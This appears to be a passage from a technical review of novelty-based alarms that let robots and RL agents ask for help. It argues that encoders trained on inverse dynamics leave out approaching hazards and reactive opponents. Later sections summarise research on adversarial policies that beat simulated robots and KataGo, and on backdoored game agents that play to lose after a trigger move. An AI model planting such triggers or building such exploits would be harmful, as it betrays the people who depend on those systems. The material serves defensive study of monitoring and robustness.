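The random-dot test by Ivashkov and colleagues was one of four in the same white square:

- Two dots that the agent moves separately have four controllable coordinates.
- Two dots that move together have two.
- One controlled dot beside one random dot has two.
- Two separately controlled dots, a linked pair and a random dot have six.

In each case, the features varied appreciably in as many directions as there were controllable coordinates. This demonstrates filtering more clearly than Pendharkar's controllability-based result, because the encoder kept the controlled dots while dropping the random one from the same picture.

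The linked pair may be more informative about hazards than the random dot. Ivashkov and colleagues sampled dot positions at random, so the gap between the linked dots presumably varied between examples, but it stayed the same within each example because both dots moved by the same amount. The agent could therefore predict the gap perfectly but could not change it. The features had only two directions, and the pair's position used both, so the features could not also represent the gap.

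The researchers acknowledge that their training may discard information that later tasks need, but they "consider this a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable for a model that plans the movements of a dot or a gripper, since a randomly moving dot is only a distraction. But discarding information is a problem when the model is used to decide when to ask for help, because the lost information can include the reason for asking.

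The loss can also be partial. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) tested inverse-dynamics training on a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block. The agent controls the block only through contact, and many actions don't move it. A linear probe recovered the block's orientation with an R² of 0.51, compared with 0.79 for a model that spreads its features evenly and has no inverse loss. Their success rates were 87% and 93%, respectively. Ivashkov and colleagues found a similar gap on this task with a linear probe (0.66 against 0.93), but a small neural network narrowed it (0.88 against 0.99). Their features therefore contained much of the orientation information in a form that a linear probe couldn't easily read.

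### Predictable and unpredictable hazards

A falling object follows a predictable path, so removing it would do little to reduce a forward loss. Pendharkar's patch, by contrast, changed by coin flip, and Ivashkov and colleagues' dot moved at random. In one of Pendharkar's test worlds, the plain JEPA kept the patch perfectly when the patch never changed, but averaged only 0.61 when the patch changed by coin flip. Pendharkar did not report this check for the controllability-based version.

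An earlier study, *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), covers part of that gap. It used pictures with three dots, each in its own colour channel. The agent controlled one dot, and another moved unpredictably. The third started each episode in a different place but stayed still throughout, so it was uncontrollable but perfectly predictable. The study trained an inverse-dynamics encoder together with a forward model, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, with no information bottleneck in the loss. Two other methods, VICReg and SimCLR, predicted the next features, each with its own rule to stop all the features from becoming the same.

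A linear probe then estimated where the dots were over 17 frames. The table shows its typical error in a square with sides of length 1.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
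| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

A probe located the controlled dot well from the inverse-dynamics features, but its error on the still dot was barely lower than guessing the centre and no lower than with an untrained encoder. Perfect predictability was therefore not enough to get an uncontrollable object into the features, even with a forward model and no bottleneck. However, the probe was linear and mostly read the forward model's predictions, so it could have missed information about the still dot in the encoder's output.

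The two feature-predicting methods had the opposite problem, capturing the still dot but locating the controlled one poorly. The study's authors explain that features that hardly change are the easiest to predict, so training settles on the slowest things in view. They suspect that a model trained on dashboard video might represent drifting clouds instead of the behaviour of traffic. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports the same preference for slow features in two other predictive designs. Steady motion can also be hard to classify, as the theoretical analysis in *H-JEPA* (2026) cannot distinguish a predictably moving clock or fan from the background.

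A forward objective may therefore preserve a falling rock in the representation, but everything else that is predictable also takes up capacity. In *catcher*, forward information preserved the fruit even with circles bouncing behind it. Rakelly and colleagues caution that an encoder with limited capacity could lose the fruit if the moving background were more complicated. For the same reason, a van on a busy road is a harder case than a rock in front of a plain wall.

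Whether a path is predictable also depends on what the encoder receives. Ivashkov and colleagues point out that their encoder processes one frame at a time and so cannot represent speed. Suppose that some rocks fall at two metres a second and others at six. A single picture of a rock doesn't show where it will be half a second later, because the two speeds lead to positions two metres apart. A forward model that receives only this picture can't fully predict the rock's path, so the forward loss favours an encoder that leaves the rock out. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module received four frames at once, which can reveal speed, so it might be able to predict the same rock's path.

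Moving objects can also damage the features that describe the agent itself. *CF-JEPA* retested Ivashkov and colleagues' method with coloured rectangles sliding along the edge of the picture at constant speed. On a task in which a thin two-jointed arm reaches for a target, adding two rectangles cut the success rate from 66% to 10%. The features then varied in only one direction, and a decoder could no longer redraw the arm from them. On the block-pushing task, the method coped with two rectangles, but its success rate fell from 86% to 27% with 64. A novelty score built on features that hardly vary would miss changes in the arm's own position as well as hazards. However, the rectangles never touched the arm, and *CF-JEPA* assumes that uncontrollable things never affect controllable ones. *CF-JEPA* says that a person working next to the robot would require an extended model.

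### The missing test of the score

*Catcher* is the only one of these experiments with a predictable object that falls, and its inverse encoder had no forward model. The experiments with both kinds of loss used dots and rectangles that could not harm the agent. More importantly, Rakelly and colleagues, Pendharkar, and Ivashkov and colleagues measured only what a decoder could recover and how well an agent performed. None of them measured a novelty score or let an agent ask for help.

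Decoding an object from the features is an imperfect substitute for measuring its novelty score. A linear probe can amplify a trace of the rock that is too faint to affect a distance-based score. A probe may also fail to locate an object that never appeared in training, even if its unfamiliar pixels produce a high score.

Boylan and Hokamp came closer to testing a score. They compared their forward model's error on the true next frame with its error after they swapped in a frame from another recording. The error rose in at least 99.95% of cases, and on the block-pushing task it was 40 times as large on average. But the swap changed the agent's position along with everything else, so a model that represented only the agent could also have passed. A test for hazards would change the uncontrollable object and leave the agent where it was.

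Researchers could adapt *Catcher* by replacing the fruit with a rock that the paddle has to dodge. They would train encoders with the inverse loss alone, with both losses of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and with forward information, and compare them with an untrained encoder. They would compute the same distance-based score from each encoder's output and, as a reference, a score from the true positions of the paddle and the rock. A mentor that knows how to dodge would take over the paddle whenever an alarm went off.

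The training recordings would need two versions, one with no rocks and one where rocks fall only near the edges of the screen, far from the paddle. The test for the second version drops a rock directly above the paddle. The rock's pixels are then familiar and only its position relative to the paddle is new, so an alarm could not come merely from an odd-looking object. The rock should fall straight in some tests and jump sideways at random in others, to separate predictable hazards from unpredictable ones. The researchers should also compare recordings of a paddle that moves at random with recordings of one that dodges.

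Each score would need a threshold with the same false alarm rate, or a score could look good by triggering alarms constantly. Even at the same rate, some alarms would coincide with a fall by chance. If 1% of ordinary frames trigger an alarm, independently of one another, and a fall lasts 50 frames, the chance of at least one alarm during the fall is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A score with no information about the rock would therefore seem to give warning in about two falls out of five. To account for this, each score should be compared with its results in rock-free episodes of the same length, and with an agent that asks for help equally often at random moments. Adding a harmless flickering lamp would show whether a score can detect the rock without reacting to every change on the screen.

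The experiment would mainly measure how often the alarm sounds before contact, how much lead time it leaves and how many hits the mentor prevents. If the inverse-trained score stays at its chance rate until the rock lands, while the score from true positions rises during the fall, that would confirm the predicted failure in this game. If the untrained encoder also gives early warning, the inverse training itself removed the signal. If the inverse-trained score reacts early to an unfamiliar rock but not to a familiar one above the paddle, its warnings depend on unfamiliar appearance and would miss an ordinary van on a collision course.

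## The oncoming vehicle: how the distance score behaves step by step

Even without that experiment, the formula for a distance-based score shows how it behaves when the encoder leaves out the hazard. Write u(s) for the nearest-neighbour score, the distance from the features of s to those of the closest stored state sᵢ. As before, y is the controllable part of the state, w is the hazard and e is everything else. Suppose that the features don't depend on w, so that φ(y, w₁, e) = φ(y, w₂, e). Then

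u(y, w₁, e) = minᵢ ‖φ(y, w₁, e) − φ(sᵢ)‖

= minᵢ ‖φ(y, w₂, e) − φ(sᵢ)‖ = u(y, w₂, e)

The score is therefore the same whether the van is absent, forty metres away or four. Storing more training states doesn't help, because the distances to the extra states are also the same with and without the van. If the features contain a faint trace of the van, the score can change only as much as they do:

|u(s) − u(s′)| ≤ ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

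The same substitution works for any score that depends only on the features, including several that robot engineers use. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) describes a robot that compares its current features with stored ones and asks an expert for guidance when the similarity is too low. A baseline in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) stores features from both successful and failed runs, and subtracts the distance to the failures from the distance to the successes. If the features leave out the van, its approach changes neither distance, even when the failed runs include crashes.

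*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that closely resembles the delivery robot's, built for a humanoid robot that restocks crisps in a replica supermarket. The score uses 17 numbers: seven joint positions for each arm, whether each hand is open, and the angle of the waist. A network encodes these numbers, and the score is the distance from the encoding to the nearest cluster of training features, scaled by that cluster's spread. The robot's three cameras feed its policy but not the score.

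Sala Sisó and colleagues used the score to diagnose problems and suggest that it could also trigger human intervention. They argue that the policy is likely to mishandle a state with a high score. Even if so, a state with a low score can still be dangerous. A trolley rolling towards the robot changes none of the 17 numbers until it hits, unless the policy reacts to the camera image by moving the arms unusually. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* instead uses an encoded three-dimensional scan of the scene to compute its distance, and that scan could include a trolley.

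### Never Give Up and its successors

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a nearest-neighbour score to reward a game-playing agent for exploring. The score compares features from an encoder f, which is trained with an inverse loss to capture what the agent can control. The paper calls these features the "controllable state" and explains the choice with the example of a busy city, where an agent that scored every change as novel could collect reward from passing pedestrians and vehicles without doing anything. The score is therefore designed to ignore traffic, which makes sense for exploration but not for an alarm.

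The agent starts each episode, or run of the game, with an empty memory and adds its features at every step. The reward for a new observation x is

r_episodic = 1 / (√(Σᵢ K(f(x), fᵢ)) + c)

K(f(x), fᵢ) = ε / (d² / d_m² + ε)

The sum runs over the k nearest stored features fᵢ. Here d is the distance from f(x) to fᵢ, d_m² is a running average of the squared distances to the neighbours, and c and ε are both 0.001. K is 1 for an exact match and close to 0 for distant features, so the sum roughly counts earlier visits to the same place. The reward is about 0.32 with ten exact matches and about 9.9 with ten neighbours at the typical distance d_m. A vehicle that f leaves out does not affect either reward. The full algorithm also sets very small distances to zero before computing K, which could remove any small effect a vehicle has on f(x).

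An alarm would need a memory of the whole of training, since an empty one makes everything look new at the start of each run. It would also need some way to register the vehicle, and the second factor in the reward might provide this:

r = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

α = 1 + (err − μ) / σ

Here err is the copying error described earlier, which comes from random network distillation, and μ and σ are its running mean and standard deviation. In Badia and colleagues' agent, the copying network and the network it copies both receive the screen itself, so an unfamiliar vehicle could raise the error even if f leaves the vehicle out. Römer and colleagues compute the error on policy features, so their version can't detect anything those features lack.

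The second factor only partly restores sensitivity. It multiplies the first, so the vehicle's effect on the score depends on how familiar the agent's own position is. If that position matches ten stored ones, the largest possible factor raises the reward from 0.32 to 1.6, still far below the 9.9 for a position at the typical distance. If the agent is already at the typical distance, the factor could raise 9.9 to about 50, which might set off an alarm. The factor also fades during training as the copying network improves, so an engineer would have to stop training the network before using the factor as an alarm.

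Distractors can raise the copying error too. Badia and colleagues found that the factor helped in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a single-policy version of their agent scored 8,700 with it and 3,000 without. In *Pitfall!*, the same agent scored 9,400 with it and 15,200 without, although the scores varied widely between runs. Their suggested explanations include that the on-screen timer kept producing spurious novelty, and that agents rewarded in this way tend to keep "interacting with danger". If the second is right, the copying error does respond to some hazards, but using it as a reward draws the agent towards them.

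*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later agent that kept both factors. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) dropped the second in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*. When they added a block of white noise to the screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the performance of *Never Give Up* fell sharply, and they attributed the drop to random network distillation. Their replacement computes short-term and long-term novelty from action-prediction features, and its average game score hardly changed with the noise. It was also the first agent to reach the end of *Pitfall!*. These are good reasons to drop the second factor in a game, but that factor was the only part of the novelty score that bypassed the controllability filter. Without it, a vehicle that the features leave out cannot affect the novelty score before contact.

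Another successor, called E3B, also uses inverse-dynamics features but measures distance differently:

b = φ(o)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o)

The matrix C summarises how much the features have varied in each direction during the episode, plus a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Dividing by C makes a change count for more in directions where the features have varied little. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) reports that the nearest-neighbour score from *Never Give Up* did considerably worse than E3B in small grid worlds. The paper suggests that one large-scale feature can dominate a plain distance and hide more informative features.

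Rescaling could also make a faint trace of a hazard detectable. In the earlier example, a van that drove forty metres moved the features by only 0.4. If the features usually vary by 0.02 in that direction, 0.4 is twenty times the usual amount and would stand out. But rescaling cannot recover a van that is missing from the features altogether. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), E3B's bonus in simple navigation tasks amounts roughly to counting how often the agent has visited each position.

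Researchers now use similar distances for other purposes. *CF-JEPA* plans a robot's movements by measuring the distance to a goal in 128 controllable features, leaving out the 64 meant to hold everything else. An obstacle that appears only in those 64 would not increase the measured distance to the goal. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour score with a language model to compare the features of each correct answer with those of recent ones, but these features do not come from inverse-dynamics training.

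### A wrong-way vehicle in lane 2

Suppose an agent drives on a straight road with seven lanes. It uses lanes 1 to 3, lane 4 is a divider, and the vehicles it met in training all passed in lanes 5 to 7. The raw state consists of three numbers: the agent's lane, the other vehicle's lane, and the number of steps until the two draw level. The memory contains every combination of these numbers that was possible in training. The features contain only the agent's lane.

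A vehicle going the wrong way appears in lane 2, six steps ahead of the agent, which is also in lane 2. The most similar stored state has a vehicle at the same distance in lane 5, so the raw-state score is 5 − 2 = 3. The features match a stored state exactly, so the feature score is 0. If the agent asks for help, it drives straight on for the two steps the mentor takes to answer, and the swerve takes one more step.

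| Steps to contact | Raw-state score | Feature score | What happens if the agent first asks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | It swerves with three steps to spare |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | It swerves with two steps to spare |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | It swerves with one step to spare |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | It swerves just in time |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | The answer arrives at contact, too late |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | The answer arrives after contact |
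| 0 | 3.2 | 1 | The vehicles have already collided |

Asking is useful only while the vehicle is at least three steps away. With a threshold of half a lane, an agent using the raw-state score asks when it first sees the vehicle, six steps before contact, while an agent using the feature score asks only at contact. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the feature score during the approach is the same as it was on every ordinary day of training.

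The feature score rises at contact only if the collision leaves the agent somewhere new. The last row assumes that the collision throws the agent onto the divider, one lane from the nearest position in its memory. If the collision pushed the agent into lane 3 instead, the score would stay at 0 even after the crash, because lane 3 is familiar.

The raw-state score has weaknesses too. It measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, so it stays at 3 as the vehicle gets closer. If the agent were in lane 3 and the wrong-way vehicle in lane 1, the score would be 4, although the two would pass each other safely. The example also has a complete memory and no distractors. With a sparse memory, ordinary states would score highly too, a problem Hou and colleagues describe for distance-based scores early in exploration.

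### What the agent met in training

The values in the feature column are for an encoder that ignores the vehicle completely. A real encoder may or may not do this, depending on what the agent encountered in training. A low score can also have different causes.

In the example, the agent often had vehicles in view, but they never affected it, so training can push the encoder to leave them out. This omission may well carry over from lane 5 to lane 2, because a convolutional encoder detects the same patterns everywhere in the image, although later layers can treat different positions differently.

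Pendharkar's results suggest that an encoder usually drops this kind of background, though not always completely. The study estimated how much information the features contained about the uncontrollable, relevant patch. Complete information would be 0.69 nats, or one bit. For inverse dynamics trained on random actions, the estimate was 0.00 nats in the main test world and averaged 0.08 in the small grid world. The study also used a linear classifier, whose accuracy in the grid world averaged 0.60 and varied between runs. Pendharkar attributes this to random actions that happened to carry a little information about the patch in some runs.

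If the behaviour policy swerved around wrong-way vehicles in training, the features may include those vehicles, as with the driver who braked for vans. But the memory then contains wrong-way vehicles too. Suppose they appeared in lanes 1, 2 and 3, at every distance. A vehicle in lane 2, six steps away, then matches a stored state exactly, so even the raw-state score is 0. Better features can't raise the score, because the situation is familiar.

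A low score is appropriate here if the agent has learned to dodge, but misleading if a human did the dodging and the agent learned to imitate it badly. The score may still detect new variants. For example, if the training vehicles appeared only in lanes 1 and 3, a vehicle in lane 2 would have a raw-state score of 1, and the feature-based score could also be 1 if the features retained the vehicle's lane.

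The supermarket robot shows that a policy can fail in states its training data covers. Sala Sisó and colleagues retrained it twice on a mixture of human demonstrations and its own attempts, including human corrections. Its success rate was 42% after the first round and 22% after the second, over 50 trials each. The later policies had drifted away from the human demonstrations, but the combined data still covered their states, because it included 116 of the robot's own attempts, 75 of which had failed. A distance to the combined data would therefore have given little warning, whereas a distance to the demonstrations alone revealed the drift.

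**Kinds of hazard absent from training.** If no vehicle appeared in training, the encoder had no data from which to learn whether to include vehicles or leave them out. Common advice on data collection makes such gaps more likely. Sala Sisó and colleagues recommend keeping shifting objects and other agents out of the recordings because they make it harder to learn what an action does. Following that advice may improve the policy, but it leaves the score's response to such things untested.

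### How trained networks react to unfamiliar objects

The nearest available measurements come from networks trained in other ways, and their results are mixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) reports a test of a network trained to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 5. The researchers showed it the digits 6 to 9 and scored them by distances between features. The AUROC was 0.89, meaning that a random unfamiliar digit scored as more unusual than a random familiar one 89% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. But a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar digits also accepted 44% of the unfamiliar ones. The network classified one 8 as a 3, for example, although the image's features were closer to those of the 2s.

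Consecutive frames of an approaching vehicle look alike, so a score that misses the vehicle once is likely to miss it again. The chance of missing it in all six frames is therefore higher than if each frame had an independent 44% chance of a miss, which would make the total less than 1%.

Some networks respond to a new object almost exactly as they do to a familiar one. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which robot policies learned to reach for a cube and were then tested on a sphere, a shape absent from their training. When the sphere had familiar colours, every policy got within 5 cm of it on average, and the mean success measure was about 95%. The features must have represented the sphere well enough for the policies to treat it as a cube. That is useful for reaching, but it suggests that a novelty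 score built on those features could be low for a new object, though the researchers did not measure one.

Earlier training on other data can also matter. *InfraVLA* (2026) describes a walking robot whose training demonstrations never included an obstacle in front of the target. In two test runs, it still walked around an unfamiliar object (a blue bin in one run) and reached the target. The researchers credit the policy's pretraining. Two runs are little evidence, but they show that a robot can respond to an object missing from its final training data. An encoder trained only on inverse dynamics in an empty yard would lack such pretraining.

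Good navigation doesn't guarantee a usable warning either. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested how well the outputs of several navigation policies predicted collisions. The AUROC ranged from 0.30 to 0.67, so some signals were worse than chance. At positions where the robot hadn't already stalled, the policies' signals reached 0.48 to 0.65, compared with 0.71 to 0.85 for measurements from a depth sensor. These signals came from the policies' outputs, so the policies' features may have contained more information about collisions. The study's proposed safety method uses geometry and movement history instead of the policies' own scores.

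### Prediction error on the same features

The curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues uses the forward model's error, half the squared gap between predicted and actual features, instead of a distance to stored states. If the features leave out the vehicle, its approach changes neither the predicted nor the actual features, because the agent moves as usual until contact. In the lane example, the error is therefore 0 in every row before the collision if the model has learned the agent's ordinary movements perfectly.

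The two scores differ at contact. If the collision throws the agent from lane 2 to the divider in lane 4, the prediction is wrong by two lanes and the error is ½ × 2² = 2. If it pushes the agent into lane 3, the error is 0.5, whereas the distance-based score stays at 0 because lane 3 is familiar. Prediction error is therefore better at detecting crashes, but it still gives no warning beforehand.

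The alarm threshold also has to rise when the agent's own actions have random results. Suppose one lane change in ten fails. The forward model minimises its squared error by predicting 0.9 lanes, so each failed change produces an error of ½ × 0.9², or about 0.41. The threshold has to be above this to avoid an alarm at every failed change. A push of one lane would still set off the alarm, but a push of half a lane, with an error of about 0.13, would not. *CIG* makes the same point about real randomness in general, and *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) makes it about noise that the agent's actions produce.

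*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors, including distance-based and prediction-error scores, on nine kinds of disturbance in a spacecraft-landing game. Several detectors accurately identified corrupted observations and sudden regime changes, but delayed observations and changes in what the actions did were hard to detect. Contact with the vehicle also changes what actions do, so even a late alarm may be unreliable. The game's observations describe only the lander, so the comparison can't show how any of the scores would react to an approaching object.

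Prediction error might still give an early warning if the encoder retains traces of the vehicle. Pathak and colleagues' training formula adds the inverse and forward losses, but Ivashkov and colleagues report that in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module only the inverse loss changes the encoder, while the forward loss trains only the forward model. If so, the forward loss does not remove traces of the vehicle that the encoder's random starting weights let through, and the forward model has to predict them. A vehicle that moved unpredictably could then raise the error before contact, but leaves moving in the wind could raise it too.

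## The unfamiliar adversary: opponents that react

The wrong-way vehicle stayed in its lane whatever the agent did, but an opponent in a game or another driver in traffic responds to the agent. This makes the analysis harder in two ways. First, the agent's actions influence the hazard, so the state no longer splits cleanly into controllable and uncontrollable parts. Second, an opponent's strategy, its rule for choosing moves, can be new to the agent even if every move is familiar.

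### When a reply reveals the agent's action

Bastankhah and colleagues assume that the hazard's next state depends only on its current state, p(w′ | w). An opponent's next move also depends on the agent's position y, so its rule is p(w′ | w, y). Lamb and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover opponents either, because it applies only to things that never interact with the agent, such as traffic on the far side of a divided freeway.

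Suppose that an agent and an opponent face each other and choose their moves at the same moment. At each step, the agent tosses a coin to step left or right, and the opponent guards its left or right side. The opponent's first guard is also a coin toss. Its second guard covers the side the agent has just stepped to 90% of the time. Write s₀, s₁ and s₂ for the successive states and a₀ for the agent's first action. The best one-step guess of that action is

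P(a₀ | s₀, s₁) = π(a₀ | s₀) p(y₁ | s₀, a₀) p(w₁ | s₀) / Σ_b π(b | s₀) p(y₁ | s₀, b) p(w₁ | s₀)

The opponent chose its first guard w₁ without knowing a₀, so the factor p(w₁ | s₀) is 0.5 in every term and cancels. The second guard w₂ does depend on a₀, but a one-step model uses s₁ and s₂ to guess the second action. The opponent chose w₂ without knowing that action, so the factor for w₂ cancels too.

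A model that guesses a₀ from s₀ and s₂ can use the reply. Suppose the agent is back in the centre after two steps. It went either left then right or right then left, each with probability 0.25, so its position says nothing about the first action. If the opponent is guarding the left, the probability that the first action was "left" is

0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 90%

The guard therefore raises the probability of a correct guess from 50% to 90%, so training favours an encoder that represents the guard. A multi-step inverse model can learn features of opponents this way if they reacted to the agent during training. As with the van, the clue matters only when the agent's own movement leaves the action in doubt. If the agent ends two steps to the left, its movement already reveals the action. An opponent that charges forward whatever the agent does may be more dangerous, but it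 provides no clue about the agent's action.

In turn-based games, the boundary between one step and several is unclear. *GARIP* (2026), a study of agents that learn by playing against themselves, counts the learner's move and the opponent's reply as a single step, so a one-step model also receives the reply. In a game such as Connect Four, though, the board already shows where the learner played, so the reply doesn't help the model guess the learner's move.

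### Whether enemies enter a count of the avatar's positions

One well-known exploration method shows what happens to enemies in a working controllability-based score. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an inverse-dynamics model on Atari games. The model divides the screen into a 9-by-9 grid and gives the most weight to the cells that best reveal the action. The cell with the highest weight usually lies near the avatar, the character the agent controls. The agent then earns a bonus for rarely visited combinations:

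bonus = 1 / √N(x, y, c, R)

Here N is the number of visits so far, x and y are the avatar's cell, c is a label for the type of scene, and R is the reward collected so far in the episode.

The formula does not include enemies' positions. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road full of cars, the researchers also leave out c because the scene never changes. They leave it out in *Frostbite*, *Qbert* and *Seaquest* too. If the chicken in *Freeway* has been in a cell 100 times with the same reward, the bonus is 0.1 whether the nearest car is far away or about to hit it. Enemies can still change the bonus indirectly, by displacing the avatar, changing the reward, or drawing the model's attention to the wrong cell. In the four games where the researchers checked, the model's estimate of the avatar's position was typically one or two cells off.

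The other four games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, do use c. The method computes c by reducing the whole frame to 64 numbers with a fixed random projection and grouping similar results. An enemy's pixels enter this calculation but probably have little effect. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*, the groups matched the true room numbers almost perfectly, which would not have happened if enemies moving around a room had often changed the group. Choi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the clustering is meant to "abstract away uncontrollable elements of the scene".

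The omission did not hurt exploration. The bonus raised the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 13 to 6,635, and removing the avatar's location from the count lowered it to about 9. The agent's policy, like the Super Mario agent's, took the screen as input, so it could still react to enemies that an alarm based on the count would miss.

### Adversaries in simulated contact games

Most experiments on hostile opponents use agents whose observations include the opponent. These experiments can show whether other features carry a warning signal, but they don't test novelty scores built on controllable features.

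In an early example, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained adversaries to beat simulated robots. The robots had practised against earlier versions of their normal opponents for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps, against a robot that was no longer learning. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

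Contact in the sense used here therefore never happened. The runner's actions had their usual effects, but the runner chose bad actions. If a novelty score's features left out the blocker, the score could rise only once the runner's posture became unusual, and by then the runner was probably already falling.

When the researchers then hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it. But hiding the normal blocker's position raised that blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. A policy that used only controllable features might resist the adversary for the same reason, but an alarm needs information about the opponent's position.

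To find out whether the victim's network reacted unusually, Gleave and colleagues recorded its 128 internal activations over 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a density model, a mixture of 20 bell curves, to the activations from games against one normal opponent. Under this model, the activations against the adversary were the least likely, and those against an opponent moving at random were only slightly more likely. In most games, activations against other normal opponents were almost as likely as those against the one used to fit the model. In *Sumo Humans*, a wrestling game, they were as unlikely as those against the random opponent, so a threshold low enough to flag random play would also flag unfamiliar normal opponents.

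These features came from a policy trained on reward, with the opponent's joint positions among its inputs. The result shows that such features can carry a signal about an adversary, but the experiment did not measure whether the signal came before the fall. The signal was also a poor guide to danger, because the random opponent caused unusual activations but won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and the wrestling games.

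*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores each step as it happens, in a set of games that includes contact games of this kind. The victims have a backdoor, a planted weakness that makes them play to lose after the opponent performs a trigger move. The detector learns the victim's normal sequences of states and actions, and uses its epistemic uncertainty about each new step as the score. The average AUROC was 0.859 for triggers performed by an opponent, which is encouraging for scores built on full histories. But the victim's behaviour also changes once the trigger works, so the detector may be responding to the victim's failure rather than the opponent's approach.

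### Adversaries in Go and later defences

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Although KataGo had the whole board as input, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell only one move before the capture. An alarm triggered by low confidence would have come too late for a mentor to save the stones.

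The network did contain a trace of the problem. When the researchers compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without, a few channels in layer 26 responded very differently. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. But the researchers already knew which attack to look for, and they used the comparison to explain the failure rather than to detect the attack.

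Training against known attacks helped only against those attacks. In the contact games, retraining the runner cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary then won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner up. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with a very large search budget.
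- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. A fresh adversary then won 81% of games at a moderate search budget, after using less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
- They replaced the program's convolutional network with a transformer, a different network design, and the ring attack still worked.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues report that these variations look only subtly different to humans, but the defended programs did not generalise across them. The researchers did not compute a distance-based score, but as with the supermarket robot, one could stay low during such a failure, because a new variation might lie close to one of the many rings in the training data.

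More recent work has improved the training, with mixed results. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a policy for the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked* scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. Training against such partners produced more robust policies in a separate game. *GARIP* measures robustness in four board games by training a new opponent against each finished policy. Its method helps where ordinary self-play cycles through strategies, each beating the last. In a game without such cycles, policies from ordinary self-play were harder to exploit than GARIP's, although the new opponent still won 25% of the time. For driving, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that alternating between training a driver and an adversary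 converges to a stable solution, but only in an idealised setting. Robust training reduces the need for an alarm, but it doesn't teach the agent when to ask for help.

### Familiar moves, unfamiliar strategy

The adversary that lay on the ground was easy to distinguish because its poses were strange. In the guarding game, a new opponent might respond 90% of the time by covering the side the agent has just left. Earlier opponents did this 10% of the time, so every position, guard and reply already appears in the training data. Only the frequency of the replies has changed, so a distance-based score is zero for each state and each pair of consecutive states, even if its features include everything about the opponent.

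An attacker could exploit this. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proves that a small enough change in an opponent's policy leaves the distribution of states almost unchanged.

The delayed-observation test in the spacecraft benchmark by Mittag and colleagues poses a similar problem, because each reading is familiar but arrives up to ten steps late. Detectors that check only how common a state is cannot detect the delay. The best of the eight detectors, which predicts the next state from the present state and action, reached an AUROC of 0.697. An even harder test changed the spacecraft's movement only when the main engine fired, and the best AUROC was 0.636.

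Using more of the history can help. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the leading detectors of the time failed on disturbances that show up only over time, while a detector using time-series features did much better. Simple statistics can sometimes be enough. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat heavier detectors on standard tests with just two, the average over an episode and its similarity to the training data. In the guarding game, however, the average would miss the new opponent, because both kinds of opponent guard each side half the time.

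A better score would check whether each reply fits the situation. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) does this for robot swarms, scoring each robot's action by how unlikely it is in its context. In the guarding game, a familiar opponent covers the wrong side 10% of the time, so a single such reply is weak evidence that the opponent is unfamiliar. The detector has to combine evidence from several replies.

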